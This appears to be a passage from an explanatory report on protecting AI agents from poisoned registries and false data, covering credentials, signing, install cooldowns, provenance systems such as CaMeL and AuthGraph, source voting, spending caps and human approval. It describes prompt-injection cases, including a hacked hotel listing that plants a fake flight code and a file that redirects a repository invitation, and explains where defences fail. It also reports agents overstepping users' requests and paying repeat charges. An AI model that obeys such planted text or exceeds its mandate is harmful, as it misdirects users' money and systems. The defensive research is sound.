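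An agent that deals with a supplier can look up the company's number, but anyone can quote that number. The supplier could instead present a verifiable credential, which is a signed digital statement, as proof. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published version 2.0 of its format for these credentials in May 2025.

In this format, an issuer signs a credential containing claims about a subject, and a holder keeps it and presents it to a verifier. The verifier confirms the issuer's signature, checks that the credential hasn't expired or been withdrawn, and asks the holder to prove control of the matching key. The standard doesn't specify what an issuer must check before signing. A fraudster can issue a technically valid credential to themselves, so the verifier has to decide which issuers to accept for which claims.

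The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) sets such rules for companies. It builds on the existing Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) but uses a different technical format from the W3C's. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the LEI, approves the issuers. An issuer checks that the company's LEI is current, verifies the identities of the people who will represent it, and has them prove in a live session that they control their keys. The company can then get credentials for people in named roles, such as its chief executive or a purchasing manager.

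The result is a chain from the foundation to the issuer, to the company, to the person. If every link is valid, a document signed by the purchasing manager comes from someone the company has authorised. That would stop an impostor who had copied only a company's name and number. It also goes further than the UK's identity check, which links a director to a real person but not to a particular document.

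The chain is only as reliable as the records and people at its start. If a gang had changed a company's directors through the Companies House flaw, an issuer that relied on the register might have approved the wrong representatives. Real use seems limited so far. The foundation has signed its own annual reports this way, and the European Banking Authority has tested the credentials for banks' regulatory filings. There seem to be no figures on how many agents check them.

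### Signed claims can still be false

Suppose one of the UK's fake banks had a valid company credential and its director signed accounts claiming £499.5 billion in cash. Anyone could then prove who made the claim, but the cash still wouldn't exist. The signature would help a court or a defrauded investor, because the director couldn't easily deny making the claim, but it wouldn't help an agent that had to decide on a loan that afternoon.

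A signature can do harm if a model treats it as evidence for everything in an entry, as often happened in the package trial described earlier.

Websites publish `llms.txt` files for language models to read. webhosting.today (2026) found 110 such files on the sites of hosting companies, none of them signed, and found no standard for signing them. A signature would let an agent detect that an intruder had changed the file on the server, provided the intruder couldn't sign the new version. But in the files that Pandex examined, the companies themselves had published the wrong package names, so a signature would have confirmed those instructions as genuine.

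Signatures help most when an agent already knows whom to trust. An agent updating a familiar library, for example, knows which repository the update should come from. But an agent choosing among unfamiliar libraries, shops or suppliers must first work out which of them to trust, which a signature can't establish.

### What stronger identity rules cost

Volunteers do much of the work on open-source software, and some maintain hundreds of packages. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, complained that maintainers had to set up npm's trusted publishing by hand for each package and that a small spelling difference could break it. The foundation judged the system not yet ready for critical projects, partly because a package could still accept uploads made with a token. GitHub has since allowed several workflows per package, so maintainers no longer need a spare token for unusual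 releases.

The scheme also favours projects that build on large commercial platforms. Nearly all the signing identities in Santos-Grueiro's data came from GitHub's build service. PyPI now also accepts self-managed GitLab servers and lets organisations use their own identity services, but a volunteer who builds releases on a home computer can't take part in the same way.

For small firms, the main burden is fees and paperwork. A company must renew its identifier every year, usually for $50 to $100, and the verifiable version adds an issuer's fee and identity checks for each representative. This is negligible for a bank, but a one-person business might decide that it isn't worth it. If agents learn to skip sellers without credentials, that business could lose customers even though it has done nothing wrong.

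Trusted publishing doesn't require anyone's legal name, because the certificate names a repository, which a pseudonymous developer can own. But someone who signs by hand through Sigstore puts an email address into a permanent public log. Requiring legal names would endanger people who write censorship-circumvention tools or edit encyclopedia articles under hostile governments. It would do less to stop criminals, who have shown in Northern Ireland that they can buy real people's details cheaply.

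Pseudonyms with a long record may be a reasonable compromise. A user can't sue a pseudonym, but can see that the same repository has published sound releases for six years and notice when releases start coming from a different one.

### Waiting before using a new release

Malware in a popular package is often found within hours, so a user can avoid much of it by letting new releases age. Programmers call this a cooldown. With T again as the survival time and w as the waiting period, someone who waits is exposed for

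**max(0, T − w)**

Waiting a day before installing a new release avoids malicious releases that are removed within hours. The 41 malicious releases Santos-Grueiro studied stayed up for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. That is more than twice as many as the pnpm check flagged, and waiting doesn't depend on signatures.

These releases came from known attacks, mostly on packages with many users, so the figures overstate how well the method works. A seven-day wait would have blocked the credential stealer for only about half a percent of the more than three and a half years it went unnoticed on PyPI. Attackers can also write malware that does nothing in its first week.

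Malware can still be discovered if users wait, because security companies don't, and they were the first to raise the alarm in several of the cases above. The number of people available to handle reports is a more serious limit. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, who with a few volunteers closed 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 within four hours and 92% within a day. Those times presumably start with the report, not the upload, so the malware was up for longer.

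Waiting periods for updates predate the current wave of attacks. The update tool Renovate introduced one in 2019 because npm let authors withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break other people's builds. GitHub added one to its own tool, Dependabot, in July 2025, this time for security. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories (9.2%) had used Dependabot's waiting period by the end of April 2026, most often with a delay of seven days. Another repository had misspelled the setting, so its updates weren't delayed at all.

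Package managers are now building in the delay. Python's pip added it as an option in version 26.1 (InfoQ, 2026), and WordPress delays automatic plugin updates by 24 hours by default. pnpm has had a one-day default since version 11, but it accepts a newer release if no older one fits the request. A package that an attacker registered an hour ago under an invented name has no older release, so pnpm would install it by default. If users set the delay themselves, pnpm enforces it strictly and would block the package.

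Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. *YUL* (2026), a study of dependency security in coding agents, raises this objection and notes that update tools already miss an outdated package until a developer uploads the code that uses it. Dependabot exempts updates that it can identify as fixing a published vulnerability, but often it can't identify them. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined 332 fixes in Java packages whose release didn't mention a vulnerability. Of these, 271 came out before the vulnerability was made public, so a tool would have treated them as ordinary updates and held them back.

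A week's delay makes little difference for most projects. The same study found that projects without Dependabot took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a fix after its release, compared with 10.4 days for projects that had Dependabot propose every new version. Adding seven days would raise the second figure to about 17, still far below 110.6. But if attackers start to exploit a flaw within hours, someone has to exempt the fix by hand, preferably by its exact version number. Santos-Grueiro found 290 repositories that had instead exempted whole packages from the pnpm check. For a package like axios, which attackers hijacked in March 2026, such an exemption lets in the malicious release as well as the good one.

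## Checks inside the agent

A valid signature or a week's wait doesn't protect an agent from a false statement in an entry that has been online for years. When the registry is wrong, the remaining protection has to come from the agent or the software around it.

### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026), it works like this:

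1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and how to use their results.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a price or an address. It can't pass instructions back to the planning model.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
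4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

The labels have to stay attached to the data as it is processed. If one tool summarises a web page and another uses the summary, checking only the last step shows that the data came from a tool, but not that it came from the web page. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a related system, PACT, that keeps the web page on the list of origins at every step.

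In the forged-data tests by Choi and colleagues, CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack but more than halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. Attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time in the mode with no labels and 23.1% in the normal mode, where a bug dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value.

Even a correct source label doesn't show that a registry entry is true. A poisoned package name that an agent reads on PyPI did come from PyPI, so a policy that accepts values from PyPI will accept it. Rejecting all values from PyPI would stop the agent from installing anything it finds by searching there.

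### How AuthGraph compares the plan with the actions

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) proposes a more permissive system called AuthGraph. A planner model sees only the user's request and the list of available tools, so planted text can't influence it. It lists the expected tool calls and gives a permitted source for each security-critical parameter. That source can be the user's own words, the exact text of a particular tool's result, or something the agent works out from such a result. The planner can also leave a parameter open if the user didn't specify it.

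In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and update the calendar. The plan requires the flight code to come from the flight search. While the agent works, another model records its actions, and a checker compares this record with the plan. A hacked hotel listing contains instructions to use a fake flight code and visit a web address. The checker blocks the visit because it is unrelated to the task. It also flags the flight code because it appears in the hotel results but not in the flight results.

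Some tasks, such as replying to whichever emails turn out to be urgent, can't be planned fully in advance. For these, the planner marks a step where it will extend the plan and lists the tools it may add.

Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph on two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, travel and office work, and AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks. These are the results with GPT-4o:

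| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

AuthGraph made tasks take 1.9 times as long, compared with 9.2 times for CaMeL. Without the check on parameter sources, 18% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, so restricting only the tools would not have been enough. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newer GPT-5.2 hardly ever obeyed planted commands on Choi and colleagues' version of the AgentDojo tasks, even without extra defences. AuthGraph would therefore probably add less on these tasks today. Other planted commands still fool some recent models, as a payment experiment described below shows.

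The checker is also less suited to false facts. If it can't find a value word for word in the permitted source, it passes the value to a model to judge. That model's published instructions are to approve the value unless the model can quote a planted command requiring it, and a false fact contains no such command.

### An invitation to the wrong address

In one of the paper's cases, the permitted source is corrupt. A user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says her details are in a certain folder. An attacker has changed the file there so that it contains an instruction to invite a different address.

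| | Honest run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called | Read file, then send invitation | Read file, then send invitation |
| Source of the repository name | The user's request | The user's request |
| Source of the email address | The file | The file |
| Email address | Alice's | The attacker's |

AuthGraph's comparison covers only the first three rows, which are identical. Wang and colleagues put this formally. Let π reduce a run to the names of the tools in order and the type of source for each parameter. For an honest run h and an attacked run a,

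**π(h) = π(a), so d(π(h)) = d(π(a))** for any detection rule d

A rule that blocks the attacked run would also block the honest run. The user could avoid the problem by typing Alice's address into the request, but many people would ask the agent because they don't know her address.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to checks that look at tools and source types. A filter that read the file might detect the planted command. If the attacker had instead replaced Alice's address with another plausible one, there would be no command to detect, and the agent would need other information about Alice to detect the false address. Most false registry entries also contain plausible false data rather than a command.

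### Who bears the risk

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 40% of AgentDyn's tasks explicitly tell the agent to trust an outside source in this way. AuthGraph missed an attack in only 2 of 60 such samples, and the researchers excluded both from their results. They argue that these were not failures of the defence, because a user who tells an agent to act on a file has chosen to trust it and bears the risk if it is corrupt. They compare this to the owner of a document choosing to share it with an unreliable person.

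Two exclusions can't have changed the results much, but the low number is not very reassuring. The researchers explain that most agents refused the planted instructions on their own or revealed the attack in some other way. A planted false fact would have contained no instruction for the agents to refuse.

The argument about responsibility is reasonable for a folder that the user chose and controls, but much weaker for a public registry. Users can't audit PyPI or inspect every supplier's accounts, and often the agent chooses the registry for them. Someone who asks for a library that reads PDF files has not decided to trust a particular stranger's description of one. Registry operators and agent developers are better placed to reduce the risk, since one check by them can protect many users. None of this refutes the formal argument, so AuthGraph still can't provide that check. Wang and colleagues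 suggest adding separate tools that examine content or the reputation of web addresses.

### Comparing a value with the request

A check inside the agent can catch some wrong values from trusted sources because the user's request determines the correct value. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this with a system called IntentFlow. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to email a summary to their manager, but the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted and the address is genuine, but it belongs to the wrong recipient.

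A check that looked only at where values came from allowed all 50 attacks of this kind. A simplified version of CaMeL's check stopped all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 honest tasks, because it required each value to appear word for word in the request. IntentFlow stopped all the attacks and completed all the honest tasks. It relied on a hand-made list that translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses, so its results depend on the quality of that list. The tests also supplied the correct interpretation of each request, which a deployed system would have to work out.

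In a separate test, the system often couldn't tell which database or web service a request referred to. It completed only 14 of 30 honest requests when it blocked every unclear case, and 28 of 30 when it asked the user instead. No attacks succeeded in either version. The results for asking the user assume that the user always answers correctly.

This approach can't help an agent choose an unfamiliar package or supplier. The request doesn't identify the right one, as Louck and colleagues point out about a request to "add one dependency", so the agent needs evidence from somewhere else.

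### Second sources and copies

If two registries are each wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. But many second sources copy the first, as resellers of company data do. Let p be the error rate of each source and c the share of second sources that are copies. The chance that both are wrong is

**c × p + (1 − c) × p²**

With p at 1%, even a few copies make a large difference:

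| Share of second sources that are copies | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.109% |
| 50% | 0.505% |

If half of the second sources are copies, the error rate is about fifty times higher than if none are.

The formula describes ordinary mistakes. An attacker chooses what to corrupt, so it is more useful to ask how many separate parties the attacker would have to compromise. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, calculate this number as follows. For each record i that supports a fact, let Dᵢ be the set of parties that could each remove or falsify the record. The number is the size of the smallest group X that includes at least one party from every set:

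**m = min |X|, where X ∩ Dᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i**

Suppose the United Nations puts a person on its sanctions list and a national authority copies the entry. An attacker who corrupts the UN list can affect both records, so m is 1. If the national authority had made its own decision, m would be 2.

Real facts seldom have many independent sources. Pandey and colleagues counted the authorities behind the entries for 70,966 sanctioned people and organisations. About three quarters of the entries had a single authority, and only 15% had three or more. Independent support may be even rarer than these figures indicate, because authorities that look separate may use the same underlying data.

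The researchers also checked 450 npm packages for three kinds of evidence about which code repository each came from: the registry's listing, a signed build record, and a mention of the package in the repository itself. About 16% had all three, but no package had three independent sources. GitHub's build service had produced all the build records and GitHub hosted the repositories, so an attacker who took over a repository could forge both the build record and the mention. The same was true of 300 PyPI packages, 32% of which had seemed to have three independent sources. Counting even two for npm may be too generous because GitHub also owns the registry, although an attacker would still have to break into two separate systems.

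If two independent sources name different repositories, the agent knows that something is wrong but not which source to believe. To find the right answer when up to k sources are corrupt, it needs at least 2k + 1 independent sources, so three to withstand one corrupt source and five to withstand two. With only two sources, the best it can do when they disagree is stop and ask. In the npm test, comparing two sources detected every simulated switch to a malicious repository in the registry's listing, at least for packages with a second source. The comparison would not stop an attacker who publishes their own package from their own repository, because the attacker controls both.

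### Letting sources vote

Pandey and colleagues also had five models prepare payments, each based on five documents. In 54 of 80 trials per model, an attacker had planted an instruction in one of the documents. When the models read all the documents together, four of them proposed a wrong payment in 72% to 100% of the attacked trials, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Their system had the model read each document separately and accepted a value only if at least four of the five readings agreed on it. It made no wrong payments with any model and refused at most 4% of legitimate ones. In a similar comparison, a CaMeL-style rule refused every payment because all the documents were untrusted.

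These results assume four sound, independent documents, which are rare in the researchers' own data on sanctions and packages. For details that only one document provides, often including the bank account number, the paper uses the bank's records and a list of approved accounts instead.

Sources also differ in quality, so a simple majority isn't always the best rule. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) points out that for independent sources with known error rates, the best weights are log-odds, which give a source with error rate e a weight of ln((1 − e)/e). A source that is wrong 1% of the time has a weight of about 4.6, and one that is wrong 10% of the time has about 2.2, so the better source narrowly outweighs two of the others. But if a site with a 10% error rate has two copies and the agent counts all three as independent, their combined weight of 6.6 exceeds that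 of the better source. The method therefore depends on how well the agent knows which sources copied others.

Cross-checking also requires a second source. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found that consulting several sources made agents much less likely to believe false technical claims, but only when one of the sources was correct. Cross-checking didn't help when the false document was the only one on the subject, as often happens with recent events. The paper adds that an attacker could publish several documents that agree with one another, though it didn't test this. The cross-check in the Oracle Poisoning experiment worked because the agent could consult the source code, which the attacker had not changed.

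### Limits on what an agent can install

An agent that believes a false entry does less harm if ordinary software restricts its actions. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested coding agents with altered setup instructions that led to misspelled packages, untrusted registries or old versions with known flaws. Most agents caught the obvious misspellings but installed packages from untrusted registries. The result depended partly on the harness, the program that runs the model and its commands. One model detected an untrusted registry in 10 of 10 runs with one harness but in only 9 of 30 with another, though nothing else had changed.

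Security warnings in the prompt helped only with the danger they described. A warning about package sources raised detection of a hidden source from 0% to 93%, but the agents still installed a version with a known flaw every time. npm prints a warning when it installs a package with known flaws, but this can come too late because the code is already on the machine. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the npm warning on to the user in all 20 trials, and GPT-5.5 did so in one.

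Bagmar and Saraf therefore propose a fixed check that runs before every installation, whatever the model has concluded:

| Source of the package | Action |
|---|---|
| PyPI | Install, with a warning about known flaws |
| PyPI's test site | Warn |
| A private registry that the company has set up | Install |
| An unknown registry | Block until the user confirms |
| Any unencrypted source | Block |

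They built a version of this check in about 400 lines of code and report that it closes most of the gap. But PyPI counts as a trusted source in this scheme, so source rules alone would accept a malicious package uploaded there under an invented name.

A list of approved packages would block this kind of poisoning, but somebody has to review each addition, and the agent can't use a new library until they do. The list also has to specify versions and stay current, because models tend to use old versions learned in training. In tests described in *YUL*, Claude Opus chose an outdated dependency in 29% of runs and DeepSeek in 39%.

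Isolated installation limits the damage when a bad package gets through. The agent installs packages in a sandbox, a closed environment without the developer's passwords, publishing tokens or other files, so a worm that searches for tokens finds none. However, malware that waits for normal use can still run after a developer moves the finished program out of the sandbox.

### Approved recipients and spending caps

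Payments are easier to restrict, because software can check the recipient and the amount exactly. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 messages from a public contest in which people tried to trick an AI bank agent into sending them money. With no outside check, 14 models made 140 payments to forbidden recipients in 76,842 trials, or about 0.2%. With a fixed check on recipients and amounts, there were none in 69,297 trials.

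Uchibeke's company, APort, develops the check, but the comparison is still persuasive because the software recorded whether money had moved, so nobody had to interpret the agents' answers. Another 25,370 payments to permitted recipients went through, so the check was not simply blocking every payment. But these payments were also responses to attack messages, so they don't show how much legitimate work such a check would prevent.

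In the payment experiment by Pandey and colleagues, a monitor with a list of approved recipients refused every legitimate recipient who wasn't on it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, only 29% of the trials ended in a correct payment, and 18% of the attacks still succeeded because the wrong payment fitted the rules. A list also gives no protection if an employee copies a false account number into it from a poisoned entry, because the check will then approve every payment to that account.

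A spending cap limits the loss without anyone having to determine who is honest. If software checks each payment against a daily budget before sending it, total spending that day can't exceed the budget, however badly the agent behaves. *APEX* (2026) states this kind of limit as a formal guarantee. With a cap of $500 a day, a fraud that goes unnoticed for four days costs at most $2,000.

The cap has to count payments that are still in progress. If $500 remains and an agent requests two $400 payments at once, each might pass a simple check. *AESP* (2026) avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single step. It also keeps daily, weekly and monthly totals, and can require a person to review an agent's first payment under a given set of rules.

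Caps are less effective against a poisoned public registry than against an attack on one company, because many agents can read the same entry. If each agent is capped at $500 and 1,000 of them pay the same false account number, the attacker can still collect $500,000. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named limiting the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems, even within a single organisation.

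A cap doesn't prevent small, pointless payments either. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), simulated sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Software that compares each payment with earlier purchases could catch repeat payments.

### Asking a person first

Human confirmation is an imperfect safeguard for payments because people approve many things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on a second model to review the actions, and others set rules in advance.

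The rules worked worst. The published figures imply that participants with rules stopped about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for participants who were asked to approve every action and 54% for the reviewing model. The rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to about 11, but participants had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

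Users also learn to stop reading an agent's questions when it asks them often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of questions per session. In 31, the question showed a command without explaining its effect. Choi and colleagues found a similar problem with Claude in Chrome, which asked for permission to click on a page without identifying the button.

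A poisoned entry makes it harder for a person to judge an approval request, because the request repeats the false information. In a hypothetical case, someone who sees only "Pay £4,200 to Northgate Supplies?" may recognise the supplier and agree. The request would be more useful if it added that this is the first payment to the account and that the account number appears only on one recently edited page. The person would then have a reason to call the supplier, using a phone number from an old invoice rather than the one the agent looked up.
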